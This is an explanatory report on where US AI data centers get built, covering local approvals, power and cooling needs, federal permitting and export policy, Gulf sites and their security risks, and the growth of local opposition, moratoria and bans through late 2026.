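# Local opposition to data centers in the United States and Trump's November 2026 threat to tax those built abroad

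## What a data center needs and who decides where it is built

A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power and cooling to run them. Donald Trump wants US companies to build the ones that run artificial intelligence only in the United States. On November 20, 2026, he said that companies building in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. But many American communities do not want them. Voters had favored limits in nearly every local ballot measure on data centers that year, according to Bragg (2026) in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*. Trump urged those communities to make the developers pay, "but don't shut them off", according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers*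 (2026). Town councils, county boards, state agencies and utilities, not the president, make most of the decisions that determine where an American data center is built.

### Land, power, chips and cooling

Many companies keep a modest data center for their own records or rent space in someone else's. AI has led to much larger ones. A data center is usually called "hyperscale" if it has at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, and some cover a million square feet or more, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). The companies that run very large data centers worldwide, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are called hyperscalers.

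A data center's power, which engineers give in megawatts (MW), describes it better than its floor area does. A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 MW, while a hyperscale AI center can exceed 100 MW and use as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Artificial intelligence*. In November, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, ranked Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. The site serves the AI company Anthropic, and its computers alone can draw about 1,037 MW. At the IEA's ratio, running them at full power would use as much electricity as roughly a million homes. The city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI estimates these capacities from satellite images, permits and chip counts, and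 expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

Nearly all that power ends up as heat in a small space. A single rack of 72 Nvidia processors, a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips, pass the heat to water, and then release it outdoors. They do this either by evaporating water in a cooling tower or by blowing air over refrigerator coils. The second method lets them reuse much more of the water, so a town worried about its wells has reason to ask which design the developer plans to use.

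The share of electricity used for cooling varies by building. Lawson and colleagues put it at about 40 percent for data centers in general, with roughly half going to the computers. Epoch AI assumes that large AI sites are much more efficient, with total peak power 1.2 to 1.4 times what the computers draw. That leaves 17 to 29 percent of the total for cooling and everything else.

Equipment also accounts for most of the cost. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power, of which $30 billion buys computing hardware. Land is a very small part of the total, even though the sites are large (OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres), so a developer can afford to pay a farmer many times the market price for the right field.

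Developers choose sites mainly for their access to electricity. Most prefer to buy it from the local utility, which has to plan for the few hours of the year when demand peaks, typically the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. If a new customer would endanger supply in those hours, it has to wait for more lines or power plants, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center. Witnesses at a House hearing spoke of five to ten years for a connection, according to JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development*. Some developers plan their own power plants, mostly gas-fired, to avoid the wait. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry count in which a quarter of planned data center capacity was to be powered this way, but only 2.2 percent of the announced on-site generation was running by mid-2026.

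So companies look for places with spare power or plentiful gas, which in the United States has meant Texas and other parts of the South and Midwest. Even there, they nearly always build near populated areas. Of 21 large AI data centers under construction in the country, 19 are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

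### The chain of approvals

No single agency approves a data center in Utah, according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), and the same is true across the country. Federal agencies are involved only when a project has particular features, such as a nuclear reactor or a site on federal land; states and localities mostly decide where the data center itself is built, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) explains. The order of the steps varies by state and many overlap, but a typical project goes through the following.

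**Land purchase.** A developer usually approaches a town's economic development office while still comparing sites, and often asks officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, told a conference that secrecy keeps competing towns from learning which properties the developer is considering and protects the names of tenants, the financing and the engineering plans (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). Landowners may not know who the buyer is either. In Mason County, Kentucky, three men offered a family doctor $10 million for a 250-acre farm, 35 times its price in 1988, and would not say who was paying, according to a Quartz (2026) summary of an NBC News investigation. Of 20 residents there who received offers, 18 signed contracts to sell if the project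 went ahead, according to *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025).

No public body has to vote on a private sale. An owner can refuse to sell, but the neighbors may not know there is anything to oppose. Levy and Huamani (2026) found in *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* that people may hear little or nothing about a project until it appears on a municipal board's agenda. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI said in 2026 that they would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments. Saxena notes that these pledges do not always cover the companies' partners and contractors.

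Residents have the most power at the zoning stage, provided the project needs a vote. A zoning ordinance divides a locality into districts and lists what owners may build in each. *Data Centers*, a set of slides by McElfish (2024), describes three routes to zoning approval. Where the ordinance already permits data centers, the developer may build "by right", which means staff check the plans against written standards without a hearing. Where it permits them only by special exception (or "conditional use"), the locality holds a hearing and can attach conditions or refuse. Where it does not permit them at all, the developer needs a rezoning, which changes what owners may build on that land. The council or county board decides whether to grant it, also after a hearing.

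The advocacy group AI Now objects in *Establish Conditional Use Permits* that by-right approval leaves local governments no way to set conditions. Several localities agree. *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that two Virginia counties now require special approval: Fairfax and Loudoun, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the country.

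Even an unopposed project can spend years at this stage. The Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), an industry group's flow chart, allows 12 to 24 months for a rezoning. With the site plans, grading permit and building permit, the total is four to six and a half years if every step applies and none overlap. A county that refuses a project can also be sued. The Texas Tribune reported that a developer sued Hood County, Texas, after the county rejected the developer's concept plan for lack of information about where the water would come from.

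**Tax abatement.** Developers commonly ask for a reduction of or exemption from state or local taxes for a set number of years. City councils and county boards grant local abatements, and state legislatures grant state ones. New Albany, Ohio, gave a data center a 15-year, 100 percent property tax abatement in return for community benefits, according to the National League of Cities (2025). A developer who is refused an abatement can still build, but the project becomes more expensive and the developer may then prefer another town. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a rule, with 66 percent in favor, that requires a public vote before any data center developer can receive a tax incentive.

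**Utility contract.** The utility studies whether it can serve the site and on what terms. State regulators approve the utility's rates and, in some states, review its contracts with very large customers. Residents have less influence here than at a zoning hearing. Utah's regulator, for example, considers these contracts in a public docket, but the state's law on large customers does not require notice or a comment period for the individual project. A developer who generates power on site may face little or no review by the utility regulator.

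State agencies issue most environmental permits, partly under authority delegated by federal laws such as the Clean Air Act. Data centers usually need one because of their backup diesel generators, of which a large site may have hundreds. In Utah, the public has at least 30 days to comment on a draft air permit, and opponents can contest the final decision before the agency and in court. Applications for new water rights can be protested for 20 days, but a data center that buys from an existing water provider generally doesn't need to file one. Objections at this stage must concern emissions or water, because the agency does not decide whether the town wants a data center. They are more likely to delay a project than stop it. Where a state requires air monitoring before construction, that can add about a year.

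### Moratorium, ban and refused rezoning

News reports often say that a town has "blocked" data centers, but the word can refer to different actions. One is a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building them. Officials usually justify it by saying that the zoning code does not mention data centers and they need time to write rules. Seattle's moratorium runs through June 2027, while Minneapolis chose six months and exempted downtown. States can also pause other steps in the development process. In July 2026 New York paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year, and in August the governor of Texas ordered a pause until officials had audited the projects seeking a connection to the state's main grid. A developer can wait out a moratorium, though the rules that follow may be stricter.

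A ban has no end date. On June 2, 2026, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a measure prohibiting data centers within the city. The Federation of American Scientists calls it the first ban in the country enacted by voters. New Orleans has an interim zoning district that effectively bans data centers citywide for at least a year, but it is a moratorium because it is temporary.

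When officials refuse to rezone a piece of land, the decision applies only to that land and leaves the general rules unchanged. In Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, for example, county officials repeatedly voted against rezoning land for a data center that the power company Talen wanted (Spotlight PA, 2026). After such a vote, the developer can apply again or look for land where the zoning already allows a data center, and another company can propose one on a different parcel.

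State law determines which of these a locality may use. According to the anonymous Compute Law Blog, Loudoun County declared in March 2024 that its board had no legal authority to impose a moratorium because Virginia law requires it to decide each application on its merits. In Maryland, residents of Frederick County wanted a referendum on a 2,614-acre data center zone that their council had approved, but the state's highest court blocked the vote, ruling that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendum.

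### Why American companies also build abroad

Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) noted that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centers overseas and that Oracle has built some too. How much of the same work they could do in the United States depends on what the data centers are used for.

Training a model means running enormous quantities of data through it to set its internal numbers. This can take months and no user is waiting, so the computers can be wherever there is power. Serving a model means using it to answer people's requests. Distance could matter here because signals take time to travel, a delay called latency. Epoch AI's arithmetic suggests that latency matters very little for chatbots. A signal in a cable travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so it takes some 50 milliseconds to cover the 10,000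 kilometers from Texas to Tokyo. A model takes about 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, or 200 times as long. Driverless cars, AI-driven video games and some ordinary online services can tolerate less delay, and cloud companies keep smaller "edge" data centers near their users for such services. The same building may both train and serve models, so its location alone does not show what it is used for.

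Latency is therefore a weak reason to run a language model abroad, but there are stronger ones. The journalist Ina Fried, in a comment within Bragg's article, adds reliability and the law. A company with sites in several regions can keep its service running when one of them fails. Some countries also require companies to process certain data within their borders, a rule known as data residency, which a data center in Texas cannot meet however fast its connection is. Some foreign governments and customers also want AI computing in their own countries as a matter of policy, which is called "sovereign" compute.

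The remaining reason to build abroad is electricity. The Congressional Research Service warned in December 2025 that developers could take projects to other countries if the United States ran short of power. But Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and few countries could supply that much. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of American generating capacity, compared with around a quarter of Japan's, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Those countries can power a few very large sites, but not the whole American build-out.

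## Federal policy on where AI computing is built, January 2025 to August 2026

Trump was helping American companies build data centers abroad long before he threatened to tax them for it. His administration wanted more AI computing in the United States, but it also wanted other countries to run American AI on American chips. Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin wrote in *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that US policy seeks to concentrate AI power at home while extending American technology abroad through trusted partners. A company can serve both aims by selling AI to foreign customers from a data center in Texas. The aims conflict when a foreign data center uses chips or capital that a domestic one could have used.

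### Faster federal permits

On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump signed an order opening federal land and waters to more energy production. Later orders aimed to keep old power plants running and speed up the approval of nuclear reactors. The White House says 17,000 MW of plants avoided closure (*President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). That is more than half the power that Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need by late 2027. But those plants already had customers, so keeping them open prevents a loss of supply without adding any.

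The White House gave data centers their own policy on July 23, 2025, when it released its AI Action Plan, a list of 90 actions for federal agencies, as E&E News reported in *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid*. The plan's premise was that environmental permitting made it "almost impossible" to build fast enough, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk (2025). The White House also wanted to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI regulations, as Lai (2025) reported in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development*. That threat concerned rules on the technology itself, so it posed little risk to counties that refused to rezone land for data centers.

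Trump turned much of the plan's permitting advice into instructions the same day, in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It replaced an order on AI infrastructure that Joe Biden had signed six days before leaving office. The new order applies to AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, and to the power lines, pipelines, turbines and chips they depend on. It changed several things:

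- **Environmental review.** The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study the effects of their major decisions. Trump told them to find or write "categorical exclusions", which spare whole classes of projects a detailed study because such projects normally do little harm. Agencies would also presume that a federal loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review.
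- **Timetables.** Large projects could enter a program called FAST-41, in which agencies publish a schedule for their reviews on a public dashboard.
- **Pollution and wildlife rules.** The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was to revise regulations under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws. The Army was to consider a single nationwide permit for construction affecting protected waters, and wildlife agencies were to review ten years of common construction work at once.
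- **Land and money.** The Interior and Energy departments were to offer federal sites, and the Defense Department was to lease land on military bases. The Commerce Department was to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements.

All these instructions went to federal agencies, and none concerns local zoning. Many projects had little to gain, because a data center on private land with no federal loan or wetlands may never have needed a NEPA review. Revising the Clean Air Act rules could affect more projects, because states apply those rules when they issue permits for backup generators. Building on federal land is the clearest way around a county's refusal, because a federal agency decides whether to lease the land, but the developer still has to get power to the site, often across land somebody else owns.

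The administration acknowledged that state, tribal and local authorities also have a say in where data centers are built. In May 2026 the EPA published a map showing whether a federal, state, tribal or local agency issues each environmental permit in a given place. That July, the EPA (2026) announced new protections against higher electricity bills, addressed to "communities that choose to welcome data centers".

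### Asking hyperscalers to pay for their own power

Electricity bills had also become a problem for the administration. When a utility builds a power plant and lines for a data center, it normally recovers the cost from its customers over decades. If the data center uses less power than planned, or closes, households may have to pay for equipment they never needed.

In January 2026 the White House and a group of governors agreed on principles for PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states from Virginia to Illinois. They wanted more than $15 billion of new power plants, a cap on what existing plants earn for being available, and a rule that data centers pay for plants built for them whether or not they use the power. But PJM is not a federal agency, and in July the White House was still complaining that it had not carried out the principles (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump promises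 cheaper power from data centers*).

Trump then sought commitments directly from the companies. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power generation for their data centers and to pay for the lines and other upgrades needed to deliver it. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates even for power they did not use, which is meant to protect households if a data center closes early. They also promised to hire and train local people and, where possible, make their backup generators available to the grid in emergencies.

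In July Trump extended the pledge to 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them (Guillén, 2026, *Trump expands data center power price pledge*).

The pledge is not binding. States and their utility commissions set or approve the rates that determine who pays, and dozens of them had already moved to make data centers cover their own costs. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, said companies that signed the pledge were opposing a state bill that would have forced them to keep it. A US House committee unanimously approved a bill modeled on the pledge, but the bill would only require state regulators to consider such standards, according to the Missoula Current.

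Trump said that household bills would fall because data centers would have surplus power to sell. Energy experts doubted that the pledge would even prevent increases, according to *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026). The consulting firm ICF estimated that rising electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030, Boak and Daly reported. Even if the companies keep every promise, the pledge does little for residents who object to losing farmland or to data centers using local water. Trump left those objections to the executives and governors who came to hear him in July, telling them, "You have to convince your community."

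### Exporting the American "stack"

In July 2025, on the same day he ordered faster permits at home, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). The "stack" is everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips to finished software. The administration worried that countries without access to American systems would buy Chinese ones and come to depend on them.

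The order created the American AI Exports Program, run by the Commerce Department. Groups of companies propose packages to export. Each package must include chips and servers, storage, cloud services, networking, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming. The companies also name the countries they want to sell to and explain who would build, own and operate the data centers. Commerce works with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office to choose among the proposals. The winners get priority for federal loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, feasibility studies and insurance against political risks.

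So the government was offering financial support for data centers both in the United States, under one order, and abroad, under the other. The export order doesn't require an American company to own the foreign building; a local company could own it and buy the American equipment. Both officials and outsiders were unsure what counted as a stack, according to Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, a commentary on the order.

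### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The largest foreign project the administration favored predated the export program. On May 15, 2025, Trump attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42, an Emirati AI company, was to build the 10-square-mile campus, and American companies were to operate its data centers, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Five gigawatts is nearly five times what the computers at Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in The National (2025) that the campus could power up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. The campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE currently does, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

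The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The administration could answer the charge that it was sending American computing overseas by pointing to the deal's terms. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This funding is useful to AI developers that rely on outside investors, but it cannot solve the zoning problems and transmission delays that often stall American projects.

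The partnership also needed US permission to export the chips, because export controls require a license to send the most advanced ones to certain countries. Trump had dropped a broader Biden rule on the spread of AI chips in May 2025. By May 2026 the first Nvidia chips for the partnership had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. In July the Commerce Department went further with a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), that lets the Emirati government and approved companies receive AI chips in the UAE without a license. The approved companies include eight American ones, Apple and the seven that signed the electricity pledge in March.

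G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also on the list, but their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless the Commerce Department extends it. The department said the new access came "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", though the list doesn't cap the number of chips any company may send. The department made it easier for the largest American companies to build abroad four months before Trump threatened to tax American companies that do so.

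### What is at risk

By then Iran had attacked data centers in the Gulf. On March 1, 2026, at the start of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work. The Brookings Institution's August 2026 paper, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, opens with this attack. The paper begins a nine-month project and sets out more questions than answers. Google, which builds data centers abroad, funded it through its charitable arm, Google.org.

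Large data centers are hard to hide, and an attacker can take a whole cluster offline by destroying its transformers or cooling, even if the chips survive. A company with much of its computing at one such site could lose it in a single night. Brookings argues that reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not stop a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones.

The March strikes leave little doubt that data centers are vulnerable, at least in the Gulf. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. By September the UAE was revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, six people told Reuters. Four said it would probably become a network of sites across the country and that officials were considering building some underground. Two said facilities for the most sensitive data might go inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as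 planned. Spreading out the sites limits the damage from a single strike but gives up some of the convenience of one large campus with its own power.

Amazon and other cloud companies advised customers to move data out of the region, but Gulf governments could not legally move their most sensitive records, according to Responsible Statecraft. Their data residency laws, which had helped bring data centers to the Gulf, kept those records in a place exposed to attack.

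Someone stealing an AI model would most want its weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Protecting weights means guarding against data center workers and any intelligence service that can reach them, which is harder in a country where the United States does not control the police or vet the workforce. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that companies should expect weights to be "significantly harder" to secure abroad.

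Spies can also target a data center in Virginia, so the argument depends on how much greater the danger is abroad. Training models in the United States and running them abroad would not remove that danger, because a data center also needs a copy of the weights to answer users' requests.

A government that hosts American data centers can use its laws to demand data or changes in how a company operates, and Brookings notes that even close allies have such powers. The host can also gain influence over time, because data centers cost billions and cannot be moved. The more American AI depends on them, the more the host can ask for in a diplomatic dispute. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compared this to America's long dependence on Gulf oil. American management of the Abu Dhabi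 sites reduces the danger somewhat, but the host still supplies the electricity.

**Use by China.** Chinese buyers might obtain smuggled chips, or rent computing time in a Gulf data center under another name. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that China is the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner and that the two countries' air forces have trained together. They also consider it significant that Beijing did not object when G42 removed Huawei equipment under American pressure.

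The UAE says American officials will be able to monitor how the chips are used. According to its embassy, G42 is testing a system that tracks work on its AI clusters and shows American partners who is using the chips. If the system works, it would be a much better safeguard than a promise. But the pilot is voluntary, and this description of it comes from the UAE government, which has a strong interest in getting the chips.

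### What is gained

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued for building in the Gulf in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh* (2025). Emerging markets in Asia and Africa will need AI computing, and the Gulf states are preparing to supply it. They have shown a preference for American technology by working with American companies and investing in American AI infrastructure. If Washington turns them away because they are not democracies, Soliman argues, China will take its place. Whoever equips the Gulf's data centers may also supply the countries they serve, so the potential market is larger than the Gulf itself.

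The weakest step in Soliman's argument concerns China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had argued two months before Soliman wrote that China could not make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export, so the United States could bargain hard. Yacoubian and Zabin take the Chinese alternative more seriously. China's chips are less advanced, but it restricts their export less and leads in openly available models, which a Gulf government can run on its own machines.

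The Commerce Department added that the Abu Dhabi campus lies within 3,200 kilometers of nearly half the world's population and can serve them with low latency. Latency matters little for language models, though, and local customers are a stronger reason to build there, especially governments that want AI computing in their own countries.

Some supporters held to their position after the war began. Judd Olanoff, a venture capitalist, argued in the Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* that the United States should make the region a hub for American-led AI. He thought the war's disruption of shipping gave Gulf states another reason to move from oil into technology, and he hoped shared AI projects would bring Israel and its Arab neighbors closer together. The article does not address the obvious objection, the strikes on Amazon's data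 centers.

The other gain from building abroad is electricity. A site in Abu Dhabi adds to American companies' total computing if they cannot get enough power at home. But if they can, and chips are scarcer, every chip sent abroad is one fewer for American sites. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy took the second view in May 2025. They thought fears of a power shortage were overblown because much of the difficulty was regulatory, and companies would build at home once federal and state regulators sped up permits. They also warned that approving Gulf sites, even for American companies, could start a race to use cheap energy there and "accelerate the offshoring" of an industry that Trump had promised to build at home.

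The evidence since then is mixed. In a 2026 interview, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, named a lack of power generation as America's weakness, although Nvidia gains from selling chips everywhere. Brookings finds that the United States still connects new sites to power faster than most countries, but it also lists local opposition among the constraints on building at home. Faster federal and state permits would not remove that opposition, and each county's refusal of a data center slightly strengthens the case for building abroad.

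Brookings concludes that the U.S. government should decide which kinds of computing may go to which countries, and on what conditions. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had already proposed such rules for the Gulf. Under their proposal, American companies could build some data centers there but not their largest and most advanced ones, and Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. They were far less worried about other places. If projects at home remained stuck, they wrote, American companies could find plentiful energy in more reliable countries, such as Australia, Canada, Norway and Finland.

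## Local opposition and bans, 2025 to October 2026

In the two years to March 2025, local opponents blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Data Center Watch found 142 opposition groups in 24 states. Most objected to local effects: higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. By March 2026 it counted 833 groups in 49 states.

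Opposition delayed or canceled 20 projects worth about $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, more than the total value for the previous two years. Data Center Watch regards that quarter as a turning point, according to S&P Global. More local governments began pausing new projects that summer. In July, DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day moratorium because of a campus planned on about 95 acres, citing generator exhaust, water, noise and electricity rates. Two other Georgia counties had acted months earlier. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August.

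Opponents learned from each other's campaigns. In the first quarter of 2026, they collected almost as many petition signatures as in the second half of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Statewide organizations and national advocates joined the neighborhood groups, and state legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of the year. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* reported that by September some governments were restricting data centers before any developer had applied to build one.

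### Projects stopped and delayed

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted 48 projects worth $156 billion that opponents blocked or stalled in 2025, according to a May article in Fortune (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 it counted at least 75, worth about $130 billion. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The two quarters total at least 120 projects, though one that stalled in the first quarter and failed in the second could be counted twice.

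Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news site, counts only cancellations. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Those 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts (GW). Cancellations accelerated in 2026. By the end of September, developers and officials had canceled at least $260 billion of projects after sustained local opposition, half of it from July through September, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, and projects worth roughly $1 trillion still faced opposition.

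A third tracker, the climate company Relae (formerly Carbon Direct), found that opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of them and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives the total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a slip for $271 billion, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion.

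The trackers' totals differ partly because they count different things. "Blocked" projects are ones that officials rejected or developers gave up. "Delayed" projects may still go ahead, and they made up nearly three quarters of the money in Data Center Watch's first report. Heatmap and Relae leave out delayed projects, yet Heatmap's total for the third quarter of 2026 is twice Relae's. Heatmap surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local news, and says its figure is probably too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Trackers also have to judge why a developer withdrew. A company that has lost its tenant or its power connection may withdraw from a town where residents are also protesting.

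Local opposition is only one cause of delay. Sightline Climate, a data firm, found that up to 11 GW of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline blamed power constraints and equipment shortages as well as opposition, and counted only nine cancellations.

The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) presents $64 billion as the result of the bans and restrictions of 2026, but that figure is Data Center Watch's total for 2023 to early 2025. The figure matches Relae's for the third quarter of 2026 only by coincidence.

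Comparing Heatmap's $260 billion in canceled projects with the $800 billion or more that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centers and AI in 2026 exaggerates the loss. Developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years, and they would never have built some of the projects anyway. In Texas alone, large customers had asked to connect 474 GW to the main grid, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to GovTech's *Abbott Hits Pause on Data Center Approvals*. That is about 14 times what Epoch AI expects all American AI data centers to need by late 2027. Many of those requests must be speculative, and a developer that loses one site can often use another. Local opposition was making sites harder to find, but construction starts were still rising, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*.

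### Local moratoria and bans

*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang 2026) reported in June that local governments had passed more than 300 bans and moratoria since 2023, most of them in 2026 and mainly in the Midwest and South. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

The *State-by-State Moratorium Index* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown, but it runs only to April and includes pauses on other infrastructure, such as battery storage. It lists 148 moratoria in force: 31 in Ohio, 29 in Michigan, 14 in Georgia, 13 in North Carolina, 9 in Indiana, 8 each in Iowa and Kansas, and the rest in other states.

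Several of those numbers were out of date by autumn. Almost 40 local governments in Georgia had approved a data center moratorium at some point, according to a Georgia Tech count in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). WFYI (2026) reported that nearly a third of Indiana's 92 counties had restrictions by July. Local governments in California passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans between June and late October, according to LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

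Most of these measures are temporary. According to *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (Urbano, 2026), Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent county ban only in September 2026. Eight more jurisdictions approved moratoria the same week, and Prince William County, Virginia, moved to end by-right approval of data centers.

The bans have directly stopped very little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity they held up at 2.3 GW, compared with the 38 GW that developers expected to bring online in 2027. Many towns banned data centers when nobody was trying to build one there. Cancellations are rising, but Relae attributes only four of its 16 stopped projects to bans. Councils more often stop a data center by voting against that particular project. A ban can still matter later, when a developer refused elsewhere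 looks for another site, but a count of delayed projects would miss that.

Some bans may not survive in court. Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told Michigan Public (2026) that people commonly but mistakenly believe a municipality can simply ban data centers. Michigan law generally bars localities from excluding a land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it. In Texas, where counties have little zoning power, Hood County backed away from a moratorium, according to News From The States' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026). Developers have begun to sue over local bans, including one in Hill County, Texas, and have won some early victories, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

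### Statewide bills and orders

A statewide moratorium avoids some of these legal problems and prevents developers from moving to the next county. Legislators in 15 states introduced moratorium bills during the 2025–26 session, according to a North Dakota Legislature memo that cites the National Conference of State Legislatures. Two passed, in Maine and New York, but neither had become law by the November election.

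Maine's bill came first. Both houses approved it, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. In the table below, the size limits and dates for Maine come from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, and the details for Vermont and Georgia from webhosting.today (2026).

| Measure | What it would stop | For how long | Result |
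|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | New data centers of 20 MW or more | Until November 2027 | Vetoed, April 2026 |
| Vermont bill | New data center projects | Through July 2030 | Not law when New York acted in July 2026 |
| Georgia, HB 1012 | City and county permits for new data centers, except those approved before July 1, 2026 | Until March 1, 2027 | Not law when New York acted in July 2026 |
| New York, S10642/A11560 | Certain state permits for data centers above 20 MW | One year | Passed June 4, 2026; unsigned after the November election |
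| New York, Executive Order 62 | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | Until the state finishes a study | In force from July 14, 2026 |
| Texas governor's orders | Connections to the main grid, and later state environmental permits | Until the state finishes an audit | Issued August 3 and September 21, 2026 |

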